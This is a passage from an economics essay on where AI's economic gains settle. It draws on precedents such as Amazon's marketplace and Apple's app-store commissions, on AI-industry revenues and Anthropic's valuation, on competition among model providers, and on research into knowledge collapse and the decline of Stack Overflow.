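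Green asked whether the consultants had created the demand or were only meeting it, which is the most important objection to the book's argument. A government that has already cut its staff will hire more consultants and also perform badly, even if the consultants do no harm. Mazzucato accepts part of this, saying that public-sector capacity was already in decline and that consultancies benefited from the decline. Collington adds that it would be "insane" to claim that consultancies never have expertise. Hiring outsiders can also make sense for a job that a government will do only once, since a permanent team would have little to do afterwards.

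The cases in the interview are mostly scandals, so they can't show how often consulting weakens a government. HealthCare.gov is a good example of a government failing to manage its contractors, but nobody knows how a website built entirely by civil servants would have turned out.

Denmark has tried to break the loop. After an internal audit of its reliance on consultants, the government that took office in 2019 decided to halve its spending on them. It also set up a consultancy inside the public sector so that ministries would not suddenly be short of help. Collington describes the plan but not its results. Still, the plan suggests that a customer who wants to take work back should build up its own staff before ending the contracts.

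If Mazzucato and Collington are right that consultants know little, superior expertise can't explain their fees. A client may keep paying because it can't judge the advice, much as a firm without specialists can't judge an AI system's work.

### Amazon and its sellers

Millions of independent sellers use Amazon's website and pay it a fee on each sale. Amazon also sells products there itself, and it can see what sells. Firms that build a business on an AI provider's model are in a similar position, since the provider may notice which uses are profitable and start offering them itself.

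Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, studied how often Amazon began selling products that only independent sellers had offered on its site. Of 163,853 such products in June 2013, Amazon had begun to sell 4,852, or 3%, by April 2014. Many sellers have a lot of products, which raises their chance of facing Amazon on at least one. If each product had an independent 3% chance, a seller with 20 products would have had a 46% chance of this happening within those ten months.

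Amazon was more likely to start selling a product itself when the product was expensive, sold well and had good reviews. The odds were 25% higher for products with an average rating above four stars than for those with no rating. Amazon was less likely to enter when a product took more work to sell. The odds were about 10% lower for each additional customer question that sellers answered per month. Zhu and Liu suggest that Amazon either wanted sellers to keep making this effort or didn't want to make it itself.

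To estimate the effect, they matched each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it hadn't.

- Prices were about the same, but shipping was $1.84 cheaper on average.
- The products Amazon had entered ranked much higher in sales, perhaps partly because Amazon displayed its own offers more prominently.
- Their original sellers were six percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them. More than 40% of sellers dropped their product in both groups.
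- Sellers who had faced Amazon on at least one product cut their whole range by 24.1% relative to other sellers.

Shoppers gained from Amazon's entry, while many sellers lost business or became less willing to expand. But Zhu and Liu could not observe how Amazon chose which products to sell. It might have found the same products through its own market research rather than sellers' data. They consider this unlikely, partly because current and former Amazon executives had told the journalist Brad Stone that the company learned from its marketplace.

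Other evidence is more favorable to the platforms. Sellers on the Chinese retailer JD.com had higher prices and revenue after the platform began to compete with them, according to research described in UCLA Anderson Review, though JD.com entered only 18 product categories during the month studied. In *Friends or foes?*, a later survey of such studies, Zhu finds that platforms' motives and the effects on sellers both vary. In *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* (2023), the think tank ITIF argues that Amazon's critics exaggerate how hard it is to compete with the company. It cites diapers, which shop-based retailers and the start-up Diapers.com both managed to sell online.

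Amazon's fees also reflected sellers' alternatives. At the time of Zhu and Liu's study, Amazon took 6% of the price of a computer and 45% of the price of an accessory for its own Kindle. Computer sellers had thin margins and plenty of other outlets. People who wanted a Kindle cover mostly looked on Amazon, so sellers of covers had poor alternatives.

### App-store commissions

Developers of iPhone apps have even fewer alternatives. Apple's standard commission on digital purchases was 30% for years, and a developer could avoid it only by giving up sales inside the app. In 2021, an American judge ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying, in a case brought by the game maker Epic Games.

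Apple allowed such links from January 2024, but it charged 27% on anything a user bought within seven days of tapping one, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). A developer who also paid 3% for card processing would have saved nothing. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases.

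An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling that December but told the judge to reconsider the commission, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) reports. The law firm Perkins Coie says Apple may recover only costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to send a customer to an outside page. Apple has since proposed a commission of 5% to 15%, according to Moon's *Apple proposes taking a 5-to-15 percent cut from external App Store payments* (2026). Until the judge approves a rate, Apple gets nothing from sales made on outside pages.

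The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal against the contempt ruling on 11 January 2027. Epic has the support of 32 states, Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). Microsoft profited greatly from owning the PC's operating system, and is now arguing on behalf of companies that depend on an operating system owned by another firm.

The European Union went further, with a law that regulates the largest platforms directly, the Digital Markets Act. In January 2024 Apple announced that it would allow rival app stores on European iPhones, but it added a new fee of €0.50 for each yearly installation beyond the first million. The European Commission fined it €500 million in April 2025 for restricting how developers could direct customers to other offers. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction*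 (2026) gives the standard commissions that have applied since 1 October 2026:

| How the customer buys | Apple's commission |
|---|---|
| Through Apple's own payment system | 26% |
| In the app, through another payment system | 20% |
| Through a link to an outside seller | 15% |
| In an app from outside the App Store | 5% |

Epic says these fees still break the law, according to the Free Press Journal's *Apple Changes App Store Fees In EU After Long Legal Battle* (2026). Even the fee in the last row of the table applies to sales that Apple neither hosts nor processes.

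App developers still had the skills to write apps, run shops and process payments, and some did all of this on the web. They paid Apple a commission because it controlled access to iPhone users, most of whom carry only one phone. The commission came down only after courts and regulators intervened, and in both America and Europe Apple first responded by replacing one fee with another.

### Where the profit settled

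In each case, one side had a stronger position than the other, for different reasons.

| Case | Stronger side | What it controlled | How the other side could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone assembly | Apple, the customer | Design, software, brand and shops | Find another brand that buys on the same scale |
| Windows PCs | Microsoft, a supplier | The operating system that most programs needed | Persuade software companies to support another system |
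| Government consulting | Consultancies, often | Staff and experience that governments lacked | Hire and train civil servants |
| Amazon's marketplace | Amazon | Access to shoppers | Sell through eBay, Walmart or its own site |
| iPhone apps | Apple | Access to iPhone users | Give up those users, or sell to them on the web |

Control of something scarce best predicts which firms gained, while contact with the customer matters less by itself. Microsoft sold most copies of its operating system through PC makers, who dealt with the buyers, yet it earned more than they did. According to WIPO, Samsung had margins of 60% on displays and memory chips, components that most phone buyers never think about. By contrast, RCA and Sylvania were famous names in American television manufacturing, but Pisano and Shih write that once Asian companies had the know-how, the two names became only brands for those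 companies to trade.

Contact with customers is most valuable to a firm that can also change suppliers. Apple moved some of its chip purchases from Qualcomm to Intel, WIPO notes, and people went on buying iPhones. How easily the weaker side can leave also affects how much the stronger side can take. Amazon's 6% and 45% fees illustrate this, because sellers on the same platform had different alternatives.

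Lost skill is a much poorer guide to who gained. Apple gave up manufacturing and prospered, while IBM, the app developers and Amazon's sellers kept their skills and still lost profit to someone else. Lost skill seems to be the main source of dependence only in government consulting, where the evidence is weakest. These precedents therefore support the claims about switching and rent more than the claim that suppliers' power comes from deskilling. Much of the harm from lost skill fell on people and firms outside the deal, such as factory workers and the carmakers that later needed batteries.

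A few famous cases can't establish a general rule, and the scarce layer is much easier to identify in hindsight. IBM evidently didn't expect the operating system to be the scarce layer. Firms can also quickly lose positions that look secure. Nokia's share of worldwide smartphone sales fell from 49% in 2007 to 3% in 2013.

A law firm that uses AI is in a position like Apple's if clients want that firm's judgment and it can change models without their noticing. If clients would accept the same contract from any firm with the same model, the firm is closer to a maker of Windows PCs, and its fees will fall towards its costs. The model provider will collect the difference only if its model is hard to replace. Otherwise, most of the gain will go to the clients.

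## Who earns the money from AI now

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that the leading models run on, has made the most money from AI so far. A payment for AI can pass through several companies before it reaches Nvidia. A law firm might subscribe to a contract-review application, whose maker pays a model provider for every request. The provider rents computers from a cloud company, which buys the chips. Each company can count the same dollar as revenue, so adding their revenues together would overstate how much end customers spend.

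The table gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The figures come from Nvidia, *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Layer | Company | Quarterly revenue | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia (quarter to 25 October) | $115.8 billion | 103% |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% |
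| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Cloud | Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Models | Anthropic | $17.0 billion | about 1,100% |

Data centres brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue. The cloud figures are harder to interpret, because cloud companies also host ordinary websites and databases.

### Profit at each layer

Nvidia kept 56% of its revenue, or $65.3 billion, as net profit, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, was 74.8%, so it charged about $4 for every $1 its products cost to make.

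Haranas reports Synergy Research Group's estimate that customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the quarter. Amazon had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share of 61% has barely changed in a year, but Google gained three points while Amazon lost three. Anthropic entered the top ten with 2%. Its share would be 10% if all its revenue were included, so Synergy evidently counts only part of it.

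Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. It made an operating loss of $567 million. Without stock-based pay and some unusual charitable charges, it would have made a profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. Nvidia earned that much every three and a half days, and this comparison understates the gap because Nvidia's figure is after all costs and taxes.

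Anthropic is the first major AI lab to list its shares, so its accounts are the best evidence about the finances of the companies that run AI models. Other providers may be doing better or worse. OpenAI reaches far more consumers than Anthropic, with over a billion people using ChatGPT each week in August 2026.

Most makers of AI applications are private companies, and their valuations are easier to find than what they earn. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) puts the combined valuation of Harvey and Legora, which sell AI tools to lawyers, at $20 billion. Its headline adds that the AI labs "get the rent". Older software companies are also under pressure. Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday have offered customers discounts on AI products, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*.

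The firms that use AI, at the end of the chain, have less to show for their spending. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share was flat. AI may still be useful to the other 63%. If every law firm in a city uses AI to cut the cost of a contract from $1,000 to $700, competition may lower the fee by the same $300, which benefits clients but leaves the firms' profits unchanged. Profits would also be unchanged if fees stayed the same and the AI provider charged $300 per contract. The survey can't distinguish these two cases, and the outsourcing argument depends on which is more common.

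For now, AI profits do not fit the argument well. The company that makes by far the most profit sells hardware, and it does not need the know-how that lawyers or adjusters put into their prompts.

### What investors expect from Anthropic

Investors are betting that this will change. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November 2026, and they closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026). Nvidia earned far more but was worth only about twice as much, at $3.6 trillion.

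A share price is a forecast of future profit, and some arithmetic shows how much profit this one requires. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, and that in five years the market will value Anthropic at 25 times its annual profit. Ignoring dividends and new shares, the company must then be worth

$1.75 trillion × 1.1⁵ = $2.82 trillion

and must earn a twenty-fifth of that, about $113 billion a year. PitchBook (2026) did a more detailed calculation for an earlier and much lower valuation, $965 billion. Even that required between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. PitchBook put the actual margin in the second quarter at about 44%, so the margin was already high enough. Revenue was not. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year.

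Investors can pay this price without thinking that success is likely. A one-in-five chance of a company worth $8.75 trillion, and a four-in-five chance of one worth nothing, also averages $1.75 trillion. The forecast is also unstable. Investors valued Anthropic at $2.01 trillion around noon on the first day and at about $260 billion less by the close, although the company's hold over its customers can hardly have changed in those few hours.

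A large profit also doesn't have to come from power over customers. A provider that made ten cents on each of a trillion tasks a year would earn $100 billion, and no customer would be paying much more than the work cost. But investors value Anthropic at several times all the money it has raised. They must expect it to earn a good deal more than a normal return on that money, and some of them probably expect economic rent.

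Anthropic also needs much of this growth to pay its bills. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Sacra reports that half of this is due before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, are 70% non-cancellable, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, so Anthropic must pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that its annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave with little or no notice, so it appears to depend more on its suppliers than its customers depend on it.

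### Why there might be only a few providers

Whether providers ever earn such profits depends a lot on how many of them survive. A provider has to pay for training before it sells anything, and the cost is the same however many customers it has. If training costs *F*, serving one task costs *m* and the provider sells *q* tasks, its average cost per task is

*F*/*q* + *m*

Suppose training costs $12 billion and serving a task costs $2. A provider that sells six billion tasks has an average cost of $4 per task. A rival that sells one billion tasks with an equally good model has an average cost of $14. If the larger provider charges $5, it makes an average of $1 per task, while a rival that matches the price loses an average of $9.

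Two large providers of equal size may not be safe either. Once both have trained their models, each would rather sell a task at $3 than lose the sale, since serving it costs only $2. They may therefore bid the price below $4, which benefits customers until one provider runs out of money. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects consolidation among the newer cloud companies, in which he includes Anthropic, because many will find it very hard to make a profit.

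Shortages of computing power also favour companies that are already large. Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, mainly because it had to buy about $5 billion of computing at short notice, for much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. A new provider with no long contracts would have to pay those prices for all its computing. Few companies can build their own data centres. Microsoft's capital spending reached $37.5 billion in a quarter by early 2026, Sofi notes, and Azure still couldn't meet demand.

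A provider with more users may also learn faster, but this effect is weaker than people often assume because contracts generally stop providers from training on business customers' data without permission. Using AI to improve AI could matter more. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, this is the core of the business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage it. If a better model does speed up work on the next one, a small lead could grow into a large one, whereas leads have so far tended to disappear.

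Distribution is another advantage. Google can put its Gemini models into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software, which people already use, and it runs them on chips it designs. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. Athey and Scott Morton warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) that a company that controls a distribution channel and also sells AI can shut out a newcomer whose product is just as good. Google also stands to gain if its competitor Anthropic succeeds, because it has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing under a commitment of at least $121 billion.

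### What holds prices down

No provider has a comfortable lead yet. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth dropped from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, while OpenAI cut its prices. In one week of August, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, ranked third by volume of text on the OpenRouter marketplace, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Volume is a poor measure of spending because people use cheap models more freely, but it shows where some of the work was going.

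The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for large customers that had used up the tokens they bought, and that this gave OpenAI an opening. Even so, Anthropic's own accounts show that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned, but Anthropic would have had little reason to give it up if its customers had no good alternative.

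Anthropic's biggest customers have the most bargaining power. Five of them accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Meta and Microsoft, both among its largest corporate customers, are trying to get their employees to use Claude less, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude*.

Older abilities also get cheaper quickly. The Next Web reports that Microsoft said one of the seven models it announced in June matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a popular coding test at a lower price. By then, Anthropic had released two better models, and its customers were already replacing Opus 4.6. A provider can charge more for abilities that only its best model has, but it has to earn back the cost of training before rivals catch up.

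Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to train and its lead lets the provider collect an extra $1 billion a month. If rivals need six months to match it, the provider comes out $1 billion ahead. If they need four, it loses $1 billion. With an 18-month lead, it makes $13 billion, and the same customers pay $18 billion extra instead of the $6 billion they would pay with a six-month lead. The length of the lead therefore matters more to the outsourcing argument than which company holds it.

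Open-weight models limit how long a lead can last. The best of them are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. One of these, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was released in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office server has, so most firms would rent the model from a hosting company. Fireworks offers it on American servers and promises not to store customers' data, which addresses two common worries about Chinese AI.

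Open models handled only about a fifth of the text on OpenRouter in mid-2025, and large companies may use them even less. But an open model can hold down a provider's price even if few firms use it. A customer that could move its routine work to Kimi K3 has a better alternative to its current provider as soon as the weights are released.

This protection depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. Moonshot could stop publishing its weights, or Western governments could ban Chinese models. The gap might also widen if American providers could enforce their bans on distillation. Open weights also don't reduce the profits from chips, because whoever runs Kimi K3 still needs hardware. Sofi makes a similar point about clouds. The British competition regulator found that technical barriers, software licences and fees for moving data lock customers in, so a firm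 that can swap models freely may still be stuck with the company that hosts them.

### When a provider enters its customers' markets

A provider can also try to earn more by selling its own applications, in competition with the companies that build on its models. Amazon similarly competed with some of the sellers on its website.

Spellbook sells contract-review software to lawyers. After Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which does similar work, Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Spellbook could do this because it had a good alternative supplier, which Amazon's sellers often lacked. But Claude for Legal still competes for the same clients, and OpenAI could enter the market too.

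The best-known case is Cursor, a programming tool that runs on several companies' models. Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in April. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, responded by building its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. This made Anysphere less dependent on suppliers that had become rivals.

Anysphere's owners sold the company, which makes Cursor, to SpaceX for $60 billion in a deal completed in August 2026. SpaceX also owns the model provider xAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor's access to its models from 12 November, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026), which attributes the proposal to Cursor's ownership, not its use of the models. Cursor had survived competition from its model suppliers, but the sale made it part of a company that competes with them,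 and its customers could lose access to OpenAI's models through it.

A provider may not gain from entering a customer's market. Suppose an application costs its users $100 a month. Its maker pays the provider $60 for the model and spends $25 on everything else. Serving the model costs the provider $30, so it earns $30 per user as a supplier. If the provider launches its own version at $80 and also spends $25 on everything else, it earns $25 per user, which is $5 less than before, even though the application's maker can't match the price because its own costs are $85.

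Competing with an application makes more sense for the provider if the application's maker is about to move to an open-weight model, because the provider would lose the whole $30 anyway and could still earn $25 from users of its own. This reasoning suggests that providers enter their customers' markets partly because they fear being replaced. A provider might also enter because it can reach users the application never would, or because it thinks it can build a better product. Two cases are too few to tell which motive is strongest.

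Businesses are spending more on AI providers. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reports that these providers, among which it counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, accounted for 8% of spending in data from the procurement-software firm Zip. That share doesn't show who keeps the profit, because some of what a business pays Cursor goes to a model provider, and more than half of what it pays Anthropic is spent on computing.

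### Innovators usually keep very little

History gives good reason to doubt that providers will keep most of the gains. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices.

Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a chair from $100 to $90. The inventor keeps the whole saving if chairs still sell for $100, and none of it if rivals copy the invention immediately and the price falls to $90. Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits in American nonfarm businesses to estimate where the economy usually falls between these extremes. He estimated that innovators initially keep about 7% of the saving, or 70 cents on the chair. He judged that this extra profit then shrinks by about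 20% a year as others catch up, while the saving itself continues.

A simplified version of his calculation gives almost the same answer. If *α* is the share that the innovator keeps at first, *λ* the yearly rate at which the extra profit shrinks and *d* the rate at which people discount the future, the innovator's share of the total value is

*α* × *d*/(*d* + *λ*)

With *α* at 7%, *λ* at 20% and *d* at 10%, this comes to 2.3%.

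An AI provider keeps its weights secret and sells only the answers, so it may start by keeping much more than 7% of a new model's value, but its extra profit may also shrink much faster than 20% a year. If a provider starts with half the value and its extra profit shrinks at a rate of 70% a year, roughly halving each year, it ends up with 50% × 10/80, or about 6%. If customers are locked in and the rate is only 5%, it ends up with a third. People who fear the providers' power and people who trust competition disagree mostly about this rate.

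The 2.2% is an average for the whole economy, and it may include many improvements that nobody owned. Some companies did far better, as Microsoft did with the PC. If AI saved the world's businesses $5 trillion a year, a provider that kept even 2% would collect $100 billion. Nordhaus's estimate makes it unlikely that providers will keep most of what AI is worth, but it doesn't rule out their becoming some of the richest companies in history.

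Nordhaus himself has studied a much more extreme possibility. Athey and Scott Morton quote a 2021 paper in which he models very rapid growth driven by machines, where "capital eventually gets virtually all the cake", although wages still grow quickly. The two findings are compatible because capital includes every chip and data centre, so its owners could receive most of the income even if no single model provider had any power over prices.

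### If the gains stay with the providers, or reach users

Athey and Scott Morton model a country that imports AI, and compare competing providers with a single provider. Suppose an employee does a task for $50, and a provider can do it with AI for $10. If many providers compete, the price falls towards $10, and most of the $40 saving reaches the firm's clients. A single provider can charge just under $50. The firm still switches to AI and the employee still loses the work, but the provider keeps almost all of the $40 and the clients save almost nothing. Since the provider is foreign, the money also leaves the country.

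Even a monopoly provider is limited in what it can charge, because the firm can rehire people. Displaced employees look for other jobs, which pushes down what they can earn. If some of them would now do the task for $40, the provider has to charge less than that. In the model, a monopolist typically sets its fee right at this limit. Deskilling, which the model leaves out, would let the provider charge more, because the firm couldn't go back to people who had lost the skill. The employees can still lose twice, first when AI replaces them and again when the provider's high fees keep the prices of what they buy high.

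Athey and Scott Morton also distinguish a fee for each use of AI from a fee for access to it. Usage fees raise the price of whatever firms make with AI, while access fees keep smaller firms out. If a government capped one fee, a monopolist would raise the other. Anthropic's self-service plan for businesses already has both, starting at $20 a month per employee plus a charge for use.

This theoretical result assumes a monopolist that doesn't exist today. It fits a country like Portugal, which buys AI mostly from abroad, better than the United States, where many of the shareholders live. Current prices look much closer to the competitive case. Providers are cutting them, large customers are moving work elsewhere, and Anthropic's margins are small compared with Nvidia's. Users are probably getting most of the value that the chip makers don't take, even if little of it appears in companies' profits.

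Low profits today are evidence against the providers' power, but if they last too long, they can drive out competitors because fixed costs are high. If revenue at one or two providers stops growing before their computing contracts end, those providers may have to merge or close. Customers would then have fewer alternatives, which could give the remaining providers more power.

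## What happens to shared knowledge when people stop producing it

AI providers have built their models largely from knowledge that people published for free, often as a by-product of solving their own problems. A programmer might spend an afternoon working out why an update broke her payment software, then post the solution on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Other programmers and anyone training an AI model can then use her answer.

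If AI fixes a programmer's bug in a minute, she has nothing to post on a public forum. One missing post is harmless, but if most programmers stop posting, neither people nor AI models will have a public record of new problems to learn from. This could hurt AI providers by cutting off new training material, or help them if the only up-to-date record ends up in their own chat logs.

### A model of knowledge collapse

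In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) work out when such a decline would reinforce itself. In their model, a good decision takes both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for instance, needs to know how a disease works and also needs to understand her patient. She chooses how much effort to put into understanding the patient, and this effort also adds slightly to the general knowledge that all later doctors share. She gains almost nothing from that addition, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. AI advises her about the patient but adds nothing to general knowledge.

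Suppose general knowledge of a disease is right 90% of the time, and effort raises a doctor's chance of understanding her patient from 60% to 80%. If she needs both to succeed, effort raises her chance of success by 0.9 × 20 = 18 percentage points. With AI advice, she might have an 85% chance of understanding the patient without effort and 90% with it. Effort then adds only 4.5 points, so she will probably make less of it. Poor general knowledge also discourages effort. If general knowledge were right only half the time, effort without AI would add 10 points instead of 18.

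General knowledge goes out of date as diseases, laws and software change. Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge (measured by how precise it is), *c* what people's efforts add to it in one period, and *d* how much the world changes. The next period's stock, *X*′, follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *c*) + *d*

If the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is 5 and *d* is 0.1, people have to add 5 to keep the stock steady. If AI leads them to add only 3, the stock falls to 4.4. It would level off at about 4.2 if they kept adding 3. But poorer general knowledge makes effort less rewarding, so they add less the next time and the stock falls further.

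Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people's effort responds to a weaker incentive, which economists call the elasticity of effort (*ε*). At an elasticity of 1, halving the reward for effort halves the effort, while at 4 it cuts effort to a sixteenth. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a small enough stock of shared knowledge recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and shrinks towards zero if it is above 4. When the stock, *X*, is very small, the effort needed to keep it steady is proportional to *X*², and the effort people supply is proportional to *X*^(*ε*/2). Halving a small stock therefore cuts the effort needed to a quarter. The effort supplied falls only to a half if *ε* is 2, which is enough for the stock to recover, but to an eighth if *ε* is 6, which is too little to maintain it.

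When the elasticity is above 4, a community with moderately accurate AI can still keep a large stock of knowledge, as long as the stock never drops below a tipping point. Once AI is accurate enough, the community loses all of its knowledge, however much it starts with.

An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong reaction. Doctors have to complete years of training however good AI becomes, and Acemoglu and colleagues give medicine as an example of a field where effort may be less elastic. But their paper doesn't estimate the elasticity for any field, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They also complain that social media posts presented a conditional result as a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge.

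Even below 4, more accurate AI leaves the community with less general knowledge. In the model, greater accuracy helps its members up to a point, then hurts them more and more until they get nothing from either kind of knowledge. This result depends on assuming that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, which is hard to accept when an AI tells people what to do. A patient who takes the right drug gets better even if nobody understands how it works. The assumption makes more sense where someone has to judge or adapt the advice.

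Acemoglu and colleagues also assume in their model that AI discovers nothing. They relax this in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. In the example, an AI that added 2 would exactly replace what people had stopped contributing. Knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. But the extension keeps AI's discoveries fixed as its advice improves, and an AI that gets better at advising doctors may also get better at medical research.

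In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations don't overlap, and argues that including older people would change its results about stability. If experienced people do protect a field's knowledge by passing it on, that protection will last only as long as firms keep training beginners.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best evidence that people are publishing less comes from Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site's weekly posts with those on four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users found ChatGPT harder to access.

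Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release, having fallen by only around 7,000 a year since 2016. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that posting fell by 15% on average relative to comparison sites, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. They consider this a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates that questions fell by 14% on average and 28% by May 2023.

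The decline then got much worse, according to figures from the site's database reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Year | New questions | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | – |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

(The table has no percentage for 2022 because PPC Land gives no total for 2021.)

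In July 2026, people asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow, down from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014. No controlled study covers the later part of this decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison with other sites at six months because users of those sites soon gained access to better AI too. Many programmers had also long found Stack Overflow's moderators hostile, though the site still attracted more than 1.3 million questions in 2022. A shrinking forum can also lose users because their questions are less likely to get answers.

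Most hard questions seem to have disappeared along with the easy ones, though more slowly, so the losses may matter more than if AI had replaced only easy questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from about 15% to 53.8%, while the share of basic ones fell to 6.7%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the total number of questions was collapsing. If these shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from roughly 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

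### Where the knowledge went

Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents. In that case the knowledge still exists, but the public can't see it.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that established providers that learn from their users' conversations could gain an advantage over newcomers, who have less and less public material to train on. Contracts limit this advantage, since OpenAI and Anthropic train by default on consumers' chats but not on those of business customers. Newcomers can still use Stack Overflow's archive of about 24 million questions, which is licensed for reuse, so they mainly lack what programmers have learned since people stopped posting.

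An ageing archive also makes it harder for a customer firm to take work back from its AI provider. The firm's programmers could once look up almost any common problem, but they will find little about software released in 2026. Doing the work without AI will therefore cost more, which leaves the firm with a worse alternative if it has no rival provider to switch to.

The owners of public forums have gained little bargaining power from the scarcity so far. PPC Land reports that Reddit, a much larger discussion site, earned $36 million in a quarter from licensing its data. Anthropic alone took in almost 500 times as much in the third quarter of 2026.

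### More accurate people, more similar answers

AI can also reduce what a group knows by making its members think alike. Yao describes experiments by Fügener and colleagues (2021) in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more similar. People lost some of the knowledge they had that the AI lacked, and groups that worked with AI did far worse than groups without it.

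A group can become less accurate even as each member becomes more accurate. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If AI raises each person's chance to 80% but they all give the AI's answer, the vote is right only 80% of the time, because they are all wrong whenever the AI is.

Writing may converge as well. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that essays written with ChatGPT resembled each other more. In a theoretical paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one worsens people's learning on at least one subject. If a few providers came to serve everyone, everyone could come to share the blind spots of those providers' models.

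### Whether providers still need experts

Experts keep some bargaining power if providers need their help to improve models. Whether providers need it depends largely on how cheaply they can check a model's work. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task and ten are good. In mathematics, software can check a formal proof at almost no cost, so the provider can pick out the ten and train the next model on them. If the task is drafting an unusual contract, a lawyer who charges $400 an hour might need an hour for each draft, so reviewing all 1,000 to find the ten good ones would cost $400,000.

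Without such checks, a model that learns from its own output can get worse. Kallel and El Louadi cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the rarer cases.

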